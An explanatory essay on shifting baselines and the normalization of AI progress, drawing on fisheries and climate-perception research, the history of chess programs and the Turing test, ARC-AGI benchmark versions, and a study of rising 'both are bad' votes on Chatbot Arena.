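# Shifting baselines and the normalization of AI progress

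## What a shifting baseline is, and the claim about AI

A shifting baseline is a standard of what is normal that moves with recent experience, so that people underestimate slow change. The term comes from fisheries science, and researchers have since applied it to climate, wildlife and pollution. The claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that people get used to each new system, judge the next one against it, and lose track of how much the technology has changed in total. Normalization is the related process by which people come to treat something once remarkable or alarming as ordinary. If this happens with AI, a law meant to stop AI at some fixed point could be hard to pass and to keep in force, because by the time AI is near that point, reaching it may no longer seem like a big step.

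The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described the pattern in a short 1995 paper, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks of its early career as normal and measured later losses from there. By the time the next generation started work, the stocks had shrunk, and the newcomers took the smaller stocks as normal. This can hide a large decline. Suppose a stock falls by 30% over each scientist's career. Four scientists in succession would each report a loss of 30%, which is bad but perhaps not catastrophic, but the stock would have fallen by 76% in total.

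Pauly made his argument without survey data. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 later studies from 30 countries that compared what older and younger people considered normal, or how much they thought had changed. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted species than the oldest did, while other studies found almost no difference between age groups. The count is rough. It ignores effect size and statistical significance, and Soga and Gaston gave the average study 2 points out of 5 for quality and suspect that some fisheries researchers never published their null results. About four in five of the measures concern fishers, farmers and others who live off the land or sea, and very few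 concern scientists and policymakers, who would have the most say over a limit on AI.

*A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* distinguishes generational amnesia, where young and old people have different pictures of the past, from personal amnesia, where one person's sense of change doesn't match the change that took place. Generational amnesia also fits AI poorly, because chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, too short a time for people to retire and be replaced by successors with a different idea of normal. If baselines have shifted for AI, they have mostly shifted through personal amnesia, among adults who lived through the whole period. Surveys that compare age groups provide little evidence about that kind of shift.

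The popular image for the faster, personal kind of shifting baseline is the boiling frog, which supposedly jumps out of hot water but stays in water that warms slowly, until it dies. The story is false for frogs, and using it as a metaphor for people requires evidence about people. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist, called it "definitely an urban myth" in The Philippine Star's *Are People Like Frogs?* (2007). Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, warmed bullfrogs by about 0.3 °C a minute in a container with a loose lid and recorded the body temperature at which each one climbed out. The frogs that failed to leave were severely dehydrated. A few experimenters in the 1870s heated frogs more slowly and reported that they stayed put, but modern zoologists still reject the story.

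### A baseline that follows the present

The simplest model has two variables. Let C be the current level of whatever is changing, such as the ability of AI systems on some scale, and let B be the baseline, the level an observer now regards as normal. The observer feels the gap between them, C − B. In each period, C rises by a constant amount g, the observer feels the gap, and then B moves a fraction a of the way towards C. If a = 1, the observer remembers only the last period, and if a = 0, never adapts.

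The adjustment of B leaves (1 − a) of the old gap in place, and the next rise in C adds g. So:

new gap = (1 − a) × old gap + g

The gap stops changing when the old and new values are equal, and that happens at g/a. The level C does not appear in the answer. Here is the case a = 0.5 and g = 10, with both quantities starting at zero:

| Period | Current level C | Baseline B | Felt gap C − B |
|---|---|---|---|
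| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 21.25 | 18.75 |
| 10 | 100 | 80.02 | 19.98 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |

By period 100 the level has risen a thousand points, but the observer feels a rise of only 20, slightly more than in period 4. With g = 20, the gap settles at 40 instead of 20. If growth speeds up partway from 10 to 20 points a period, the gap goes from 20 to 30 immediately, then to 35, and approaches 40. If growth stops, the gap halves every period until the observer feels nothing, even though C is at its highest level ever.

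An observer like this reacts to the rate of change and not to the level. Steady progress to any height would pass as unremarkable, and an acceleration would still get noticed. (For a fish stock g is negative and the algebra is the same.)

The model leaves open some questions that matter for AI, including the scale on which people feel progress. If C doubles every period instead of rising by a fixed amount, the gap settles at a constant share of C (two-thirds when a = 0.5) and keeps growing in absolute terms, so adaptation hides much less of the progress. The model also assumes that observers rely only on memory. Someone who looks up catch records from a century ago, or old test scores for AI systems, has a second baseline that doesn't move.

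### Two billion posts and the weather

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used Twitter as a record of what people find worth mentioning, to measure how fast they adapt to slow change. The researchers collected 2.18 billion posts from the continental United States, dated between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out those that contained weather words. For each county and each week of the year, they also had the average temperature of 1981–1990 and the temperatures of recent years. Some counties had warmed since the 1980s and some had cooled, by amounts that differed with the season, so the researchers could test whether the same unusual week drew less comment in a place that had recently had many weeks like it.

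In the coldest quarter of the data, people at first commented more than usual on a week that was 3 °C below the 1981–1990 average. In counties that had seen such cold for more than five years in a row, they no longer did. Weather from two to eight years earlier set the baseline, and weather from two to four years earlier had the most influence. The extra comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though those estimates are less precise.

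Moore and colleagues then wrote the baseline as a weighted sum of temperatures from two to eight years ago, similar to the model above. Under steady warming, the felt anomaly again settles at the yearly warming multiplied by the average age of the remembered weather. At an illustrative 0.05 °C a year, the anomaly would be between 0.1 and 0.4 °C, and it would stay there however warm the place became. Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate through the 21st century under high emissions. The warming grows very large relative to a fixed 1981–2010 average, but stays only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline. On average, the weather is cooler than people would expect from that moving baseline in 26% of years.

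People might stop commenting on the cold because they have adapted to it, with better heating and warmer coats, so that it no longer bothers them. Or it might bother them as much as ever but no longer surprise them. Moore and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by measuring the mood of the posts that did not mention the weather, using two standard tools that score the positive and negative words in a text. Extreme temperatures still worsened mood after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on them. This suggests that people were no longer surprised by the temperatures but were still bothered by them.

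This is about as good as field evidence on adaptation gets, but it has real gaps when applied to AI. Moore and colleagues infer what people regard as normal from how much they post about the weather, so they can't tell whether people's judgement changed or only their attention. They also studied average temperatures, and they expect that people may be less likely to come to see storms, floods and wildfires as normal. People experience AI progress partly as gradual change and partly as distinct events such as launches and accidents, so it isn't obvious whether it is more like average temperatures or extreme weather.

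People who comment less on unusual temperatures are not necessarily less worried about climate change. Moore and colleagues call the relation to belief and policy support "not straightforward". In a simple preliminary regression, they found that county-level belief in climate change was related to temperature anomalies measured against the recent baseline, even after they controlled for longer-run warming. But Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study leaves open whether commenting less changes what people think about climate, and that many other things shape those beliefs, including political ideology.

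### The lake that froze or did not

A slow trend can look gradual or sudden depending on how someone presents it. For *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues recruited 799 people online and told them about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph of only whether the lake froze each year over the same period. The researchers paired each lake graph with a temperature graph that had an equally strong trend. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town.

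The lake graphs received an average rating of 7.5 and the temperature graphs 6.6. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports this difference as a Cohen's d of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, and 0.40 is conventionally considered small to medium. People who had seen only the lake graph even thought the town's *temperature* had changed more than people who had seen the temperature graph did. The lake graphs still received higher ratings after a trend line was added to the temperature graph, and also when the graphs showed five real lakes, where the averages were 7.76 and 6.71.

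Liu and colleagues think much of the effect is an illusion. In a second experiment, they asked 398 people whether the data contained a point of abrupt change. There was none, since they had generated every series with a constant rate of change. Still, 73% of those who saw the lake data said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, and people who said yes rated the impact of climate change higher. A statistical model of an ideal observer looking for such a break produced a similar error. Temperatures vary from year to year anyway, so a slow drift can pass for part of that variation. This is harder with a record of "froze" and "did not freeze", so a sudden change in the rate of freezing becomes a good explanation. Other causes may contribute. A yes-or-no graph takes less effort to read, and losing a skating season stirs more feeling than a rise in temperature. In a further test,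 that stronger feeling explained part of the effect when the trend was unclear.

A limit on AI can give a yes-or-no answer, as the lake does. If a rule says how far AI may go, and someone can tell whether a system has passed that point, then the answer on any given day is yes or no, and people can report and argue about the day it changes. Liu and colleagues come close to recommending this for the climate. Instead of telling the frog that the water is warming, they write, "we should define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions".

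The experiments only partly support that advice. Participants saw eighty years of data in about two minutes, so they had no time to get used to anything, and Liu and colleagues leave habituation to future research. They measured how large a change seemed, not whether anyone would fight for a rule. People also find out every winter whether a lake has frozen, whereas a limit on AI may go unreached for years and do very little to hold anyone's attention in that time. And a legislature can amend a limit on AI, but it can't change how water freezes.

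### Four links and a fixed limit

The claim about AI packs several steps into one. Written out, it has four links:

1. Judgement adapts. People rate an AI system against the systems they have lately used, so that the same ability earns a lower mark later on.
2. Attention falls. An advance draws less remark, in conversation and in the news, than an equal advance did earlier.
3. Concern falls. People worry less about the harm AI might do.
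4. The limit gives way. Lawmakers or companies fail to adopt a limit, or they loosen it, postpone it or stop enforcing it.

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This would be an example of adapting judgement, and so would users giving lower and lower ratings to chatbots that had not changed.

Any of these can happen without the next. Judgement can adapt while attention rises, since a user who now finds last year's chatbot mediocre may follow new releases more closely for that reason. People can stop remarking on something and still mind it, as the Twitter data suggest for cold weather, though a bad mood in a cold week is weaker than worry about the future. A limit can also remain after the worry that produced it has faded, because a law stays in force until somebody gathers the votes to change it, and few people try to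 repeal a rule they no longer think about.

The last link, the collapse of a limit, can also happen without the others. A company might drop a limit because a rival is ahead, or a government might refuse to impose one for the sake of investment, even if the public is as worried as ever. So the collapse of a limit is poor evidence that anyone's baseline has moved, and it is hard to predict a collapse from signs that users have become harder to impress. The whole chain is also much less likely than any single link. If the first link has an 80% chance, and each later link has the same chance if the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 41%.

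A fixed limit is a rule that forbids AI development or use beyond a stated point and is meant to stay in place as the technology advances. The point might be an amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system) or an ability that no one may build. In the model, an observer responds to C − B, while a fixed limit depends on whether C exceeds a constant, L. Adaptation can affect L only indirectly, through people who may come to see no need for a limit, or may adopt one and later move it.

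It therefore matters a lot whether L is constant. Suppose lawmakers choose a relative rule and agree to act once AI is more than 25 points above what everyone is used to. With a = 0.5 and g = 10, the gap never exceeds 20, so the rule never takes effect, however high the level of AI rises. An absolute rule can also end up never taking effect if the people in charge of it keep raising the threshold a little at a time. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, the law professor Eugene Volokh describes how libertarians use the frog story to say that people resist when a government tries to take a right away outright but tolerate its slow erosion.

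Officials can also base a rule on the recent past from the start. The Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, has changed vastly since the early nineteenth century. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee used data from the previous ten years when it drew up objectives for restoring the area in 2012, and it did not consider bringing back the fish communities.

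## Chess, the Turing test and benchmarks

AI researchers complained about moving baselines decades before chatbots, though not under that name. In *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, "a chorus of critics" answered that this wasn't thinking. She also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields took over the AI programs that worked, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems.

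The shortest version of the AI effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, whom most people misquote. In *CV*, a page on his website, he dates the remark to about 1970 and gives it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular wording, "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", is close to how the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979. Hofstadter explained that once someone has programmed a mental function, "people soon cease to consider it as an essential ingredient of 'real thinking'". In Tesler's view, many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

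In the original wording, people change what they mean by intelligence, whereas in the misquotation they change what they call AI, which can happen without anyone's opinion of the machine changing. Researchers once treated reading printed text and recognizing speech as central AI problems, and companies later sold both as ordinary software. Use of the label also changes with fashion. During the "AI winters", when funding and interest fell, some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for their own work, and marketing departments now use it freely. The loss of the AI label is therefore weak evidence that anyone thinks less of a product.

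Taken literally, the original defines intelligence as whatever tasks take people some thought and machines cannot yet do. No machine could ever have intelligence under this definition, because a task stops counting once a machine can do it. A law that used this definition to ban building "intelligent" machines would never apply to anything.

### Deep Blue

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He guessed that a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry.

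In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, examined up to 200 million positions a second. It searched many turns ahead, scored the resulting positions on features such as material and king safety, and chose the move that led to the best score against the opponent's strongest replies. Engineers had picked the features, and grandmasters had helped prepare the openings.

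Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in February 1996, in a match it went on to lose, and Hofstadter then admitted that he had guessed wrong. *The New York Times* quoted him as saying "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He had concluded that a chess player could bypass deep thinking, the way one can fly without flapping one's wings. After the 1997 match, the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison in the same newspaper to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an airplane doesn't really fly. The two men disagreed about whether the word "think" covers what the machine did, not about how it worked, and no further fact about chess would have settled that.

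John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. Researchers had taken up chess to find out how thinking works, but computers won through fast hardware, and researchers learned little about thinking. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an essay from late 2025, says that after the match chess "suddenly became less important" in the discussion of intelligence.

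### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would imitate people well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

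Jones and Bergen ran the test in this form for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), and first released results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two conversations side by side, wrote to both witnesses for up to five minutes, and then chose the one who seemed human.

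Some of the language models received only a short prompt with an explanation of the test and instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others received a longer "persona" prompt, with instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could recognize a weak machine. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

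| Machine | Prompt | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not run |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not run | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Short | 38% | not run |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 36% | not run |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 21% | not run |

The five-minute figures come from 1,023 games. In the 15-minute version, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had by then withdrawn the older model. The interrogators still did no better than chance against either persona model.

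Turing's prediction required only 30%. Across both groups combined, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached that even with the short prompt, but Jones and Bergen count only the persona versions as having robustly passed. The standard for passing therefore rose between 1950 and 2025, although Turing offered his number as a forecast and never called it a pass mark.

The persona prompt is the obvious weak point. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on seven models, and without it the models did much worse. They reply that every program needs instructions, and that to pass this test a machine has to seem more human than a real person in half of its games, which is hard to do with superficial tricks alone. They concede that the models couldn't work out how to seem human without being told, and that real people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a shy 19-year-old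 who uses slang.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026) dealt with this problem differently in a Finnish experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They preregistered a prediction that Finnish judges would identify the machine. Finnish makes up little of the text used to train models, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

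The prediction failed. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Most judges relied at some point on style, especially colloquial Finnish, but verdicts based on style were wrong more often than right. Questions about the known weaknesses of language models worked better. With only 36 games, the 95% confidence interval for the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones is wide, from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right about two times in three. The Finnish games also had no weak machine like ELIZA, so they provide less evidence than the American ones that the judges could have caught a poor imitation.

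Scientific American remarks that GPT-4.5's pass "barely made the news", but it gives no count of coverage, so this is only an impression. The change in judgement is easier to document. In the paper that reported the pass, Jones and Bergen conclude that the test may be better understood as a test of humanlikeness than as a direct test of intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, "so the real issue isn't raw brainpower". The interrogators seem to have agreed, since they made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness did *not* know something.

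ELIZA's 23% pass rate may be the best evidence of a moving baseline in the experiment. Some interrogators judged the sixty-year-old program to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. They were comparing it with the polite, well-informed chatbots they knew. Jones and Bergen expect the test's results to change quickly as people's expectations of machines change. A pass rate depends on what interrogators are used to as well as on what the machine can do, so the Turing test is a poor fixed standard.

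### ARC-AGI and the score that starts again

A benchmark is a set of problems with a score, so it should leave less room for argument. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published ARC-AGI to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but the best models of the time scored around 5%.

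The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, has since released two harder versions. The third version consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so a player has to explore them to work out the goal.

| Version | Released | What it is meant to test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Learning a rule from a few examples | About 5% (2019) | 98% (2026) |
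| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | Interpreting symbols, combining and applying rules | 3% (May 2025) | Over 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring, modelling, setting goals, planning | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

OpenAI's o3 had reached about 80% on the first version in late 2024. Someone who followed only the newest version would have seen the best score fall from that 80% to 3% within half a year, and later to 0.5%, even though no model had got worse. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay written in the spring of 2026, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the third version and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In July the ARC Prize Foundation credited Claude Opus 5 with 30.16%, and in September GPT-6 Astra with 62.7%.

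These resets hide progress from anyone who looks only at the latest score, but continuing to use the old test would hide it too. Once models score 98%, their scores can barely rise, however much the models improve. Showing the old results alongside the new ones solves this, and makes progress look faster than it does on any single version. Scores on the first version rose from 5% to 80% in about five years. Scores on the second rose from 3% to over 90% in a little over a year, and scores on the third rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. The comparison is rough, since the versions test different things and AI companies have had more money and more reason to aim at the later ones.

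Even a single version of the test can yield very different scores depending on the harness, the software that presents the test to a model and manages what the model can store and look up while it plays. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness that included memory-management features from OpenAI. The choice of harness therefore affects whether the test seems to have much room left to measure progress.

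### When a changed test is a better test

Hofstadter had good reason to change his mind about chess. Researchers in 1958 cared about chess programs because they saw chess as a proxy for planning and abstract thought. Skill at chess seemed to go with these abilities in people, and researchers assumed that a machine would need them to win. Deep Blue showed that a machine could win without them.

Suppose that 10% of possible machines have general intelligence, that 90% of those would beat the chess champion, and that only 5% of the rest would. A win then raises the chance that a machine has general intelligence from 10% to 67%. If an observer learns that fast search is enough to win and changes the 5% to 60%, the same win raises the chance to only 14%. The observer has good reason to treat chess as weaker evidence of general intelligence, but should still recognize that the machine can do something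 no earlier machine could.

Near-misses can also reveal what people had meant all along. *Summits and Goalposts* gives an example from a graduate seminar on friendship with chatbots. A student who knew some close friends only through online text realized that these friendships had always included the assumption that they would meet if one of them traveled to the other's town. The student had never needed to state this assumption until there was a text-only companion that couldn't travel.

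The essay uses an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to distinguish learning from evasion. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe kept adding circles to the planets' paths to fit each new observation, but the additions predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, other astronomers calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there with a telescope. By analogy, a critic who only explains away each AI success is like the astronomers who kept adding circles. A critic who revises a test of intelligence should explain what the old test missed and say what success on the new one would look like.

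ARC-AGI does well by this standard. Chollet's definition has stayed the same since 2019 while the puzzles have changed, and each version set out its problems before any machine could solve them. In December 2024 he also wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule allows for many new versions, but it sets a condition for ending the series.

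The record on chess is more mixed. Hofstadter revised his view after the fact and said so, but others had no need to. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to give computers adult performance at checkers or on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Someone who held that view in 1988 and was unimpressed by Deep Blue in 1997 had not changed their standards. The explanation that Deep Blue won by search also implied that search alone should do badly at Go, which has far more possible moves than chess. It did, and machines beat the best Go players only between 2015 and 2017, after they had learned to judge positions from millions of games.

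John Searle in 1980 and Ned Block in 1981 objected that a machine might pass the Turing test through surface mimicry, more than forty years before one passed. But Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 separate claims and counterarguments about whether a machine could pass the test and what a pass would mean, so almost any retreat has a precedent somewhere. The age of an objection is therefore weak evidence that someone who raises it now hasn't shifted their standard. To judge that, we need to know whether the same person held the stricter criterion before the machine succeeded.

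The usual evidence of an AI effect doesn't show whether individual people change their standards. McCorduck's chorus of critics could be one group of people who change their minds after every success, or many people with different standards, who each stop objecting once a machine meets theirs while those with higher standards continue. Both would sound like moving goalposts. Telling them apart would require recording the same people's criteria before and after a success, but the famous examples are mostly anecdotes about prominent individuals. Scientific American reports a friend's guess that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, which may well be right but can no longer be checked by asking them.

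The Finnish study comes closer to what is needed, at least for its own researchers. Segersven and Henttonen registered the standard for a pass before the games, so they couldn't raise it after the machine met it. They recast the test as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social group. But sociologists had been using imitation games to study groups in that way for two decades, so this reframing is hardly an excuse invented after the result.

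### Definitions and worry

If a limit depends on a word, changing the word's definition can weaken the limit. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft already has this problem. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and under the agreement the companies revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights depend on when OpenAI reaches AGI. An independent panel of experts must verify any claim that it has. Scientific American asks how the panel will decide, and its members would find it hard not to apply the standards of their own day. A regulator would face the same problem under a law that banned "human-level" AI without saying how to measure it. A law that named a test and a score would be harder to reinterpret, though the ARC-AGI results show that it would also have to name the harness used with the model.

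Someone who denies that any machine is intelligent could still be worried enough about AI to vote for a strict limit on it. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for sorting public arguments about AI, separates how effective speakers think AI is from how positive or negative they feel about it. One common position in the American media, which Morris calls "AI Denial", is that the technology is both weak and harmful. Its supporters argue, for instance, that companies will replace workers with systems that do the job worse, or that police will rely on biased software. Morris sees a tension in these arguments, because they imply that people will adopt an ineffective technology too quickly. She sorts narratives and doesn't survey the public, so her work doesn't show how many people hold this view.

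Jones and Bergen think passing the Turing test proves less about intelligence than Turing supposed, but warn that machines that pass could deceive people at scale, displace real relationships and take over jobs that consist of short conversations. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego, and he advised people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human.

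## Over a million votes on chatbots that had not changed

People who use a chatbot for months often complain that it has got worse. Sometimes they are right, because companies update the model behind a product without changing the product's name. But users whose expectations had risen would make the same complaint about an unchanged chatbot. To separate the two explanations, researchers need people to judge an unchanged model over a long period without knowing which model it is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such judgments in the public voting log of the website Chatbot Arena. The log recorded each verdict when it was given, unlike the famous anecdotes about chess.

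### Four buttons

University researchers started the site in spring 2023, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two AI models side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for Model A, Model B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation can't affect the verdict. The votes feed a public ranking that AI companies often cite.

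Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading scale. Voters can choose between A and B by comparing the responses on the screen, but "Both are bad" is an absolute judgement that depends on the voter's own standard. LMArena, which later ran the site, tells visitors they may find that both responses "aren't up to your standards".

Chen and colleagues used votes from 1 May 2023, two days after the site added the "both are bad" button, to 14 August 2024. Of about 1.8 million votes, they kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were frozen, meaning that the version could not change. They left out 23 model names that could refer to different versions at different times. Some frozen models were dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, which the seller promises not to change. Others had open weights, meaning that the numbers that make up the trained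 model were published in one fixed release. If voters reject the same two frozen models more often in 2024 than in 2023, the cause must be a change in the voters, their questions, or how the models and the website were run.

### When a voter rejects both answers

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having quality q_A and q_B, and has a threshold r, the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls short:

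max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose a voter perceives answer A as a 6 and answer B as a 4. With a threshold of 5, the voter picks A. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, although the gap between A and B has not changed.

A voter who reads more closely and notices more mistakes would have the same effect. An answer that seemed like a 6 might now seem like a 4.5, below even the old threshold of 5. Chen and colleagues call the voter "pickier" in either case, and the votes can't show which one happened. Harder questions would also lower the quality of the answers, even if the voter hadn't changed, so much of the study consists of checks for this and similar problems.

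The model doesn't determine what should happen to the comparisons, but Chen and colleagues expected them to stay stable, because picking the better of two visible answers requires no remembered standard. If voters had instead become careless, the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that picked a winner would have drifted towards 50%.

### More rejections, same ranking

Chen and colleagues compared votes on each pair of models only with votes on the same pair at other times. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The share of votes for one of the answers fell by about as much, and the share of ties did not change.

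This trend comes from many overlapping pairs, because models come and go on the site. Ninety-two percent of the votes date from 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that the site had tested for only about two months. But fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024, and the share of rejections rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose about 1.5 percentage points a month, close to the main estimate.

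The ranking was much steadier. When voters in 2024 picked a winner between two models of clearly different strength, they picked the stronger one about two-thirds of the time, and the monthly trend was 0.00 points (standard error 0.13). Over the same months, rejections of the same pairs rose by about 14 points. In early 2023, when the site had few votes on a small set of early models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, and it recovered only about half of that. The evidence that comparisons hold steady therefore comes mostly from 2024.

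Across the whole site, including models that were not frozen, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% of the time in August 2024. The models had improved enormously in between. The site rates models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and a model with a lead of D points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The average rating rose by 245 points. A model rated that far above another would be expected to score about 80% against it. Chen and colleagues averaged over all possible pairings and found that a model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet people were about as dissatisfied as before. For the same pair of unchanged models, the rejection rate rose by an estimated 17.8 percentage points over the period. Rough subtraction suggests that better models alone would have lowered the site's rejection rate by almost 17 percentage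 points, but harsher verdicts cancelled this out. The adapting-baseline model predicts something similar, since an observer whose baseline follows the present feels a steady gap however far the technology has come.

The first and last months match partly by luck. On 7 August 2024, a week before the data end, traffic surged and rejections of frozen pairs jumped by almost 9 points. Chen and colleagues don't know why. Without that week, the monthly trend is still 1.56 points, but the site's overall rejection rate, which was as low as 13.8% in other months, would probably have ended below where it began.

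### Were the questions harder?

People who learn what AI can do may give it harder tasks, and this is the most serious rival explanation. The log contains no text of the questions or answers. It does contain the language, the length, and labels for features such as code, mathematics, complexity and specialist knowledge. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for these, the trend fell only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. It was positive in each of the seven most common languages, from 1.52 points in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean. They also repeated the analysis on smaller groups of votes:

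| Votes included | Average share "both are bad" | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 17.1% | 1.71 |
| Easy English questions with a single reply | 14.7% | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 13.0% | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models | 23.2% | 2.12 |
| Models with stable answer length | 11.9% | 1.16 |
| Dated models with stable answer length | 10.8% | 0.97 |

The last two rows address the possibility that a company might run an unchanged model with new hidden instructions or a new length limit, which would often change how much the model writes. Only 8 of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked passed their strict test for stable length. The trend is smallest for these models, but voters also rejected them less often to begin with. In every row, the monthly rise is roughly a tenth of the average rejection rate. The groups hardly differ in proportion, so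 the smaller trend gives little reason to think that changes of this kind explain part of the rise.

The labels are crude, though. Together with the other recorded features of the questions, they explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, so two questions with identical labels can differ a lot in difficulty. Chen and colleagues calculated that the unrecorded features would have to bias the trend 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones to produce the whole trend. That figure assumes that a full description of the questions would explain little more of the variation than the labels do. If it explained 10%, the factor would fall to 2.7, making unrecorded features a much more plausible explanation. The best test would use identical questions. The closest substitute was a set of questions that recur often, which gave an estimate of 1.61 points with a standard error of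 0.96, too imprecise to rule out zero.

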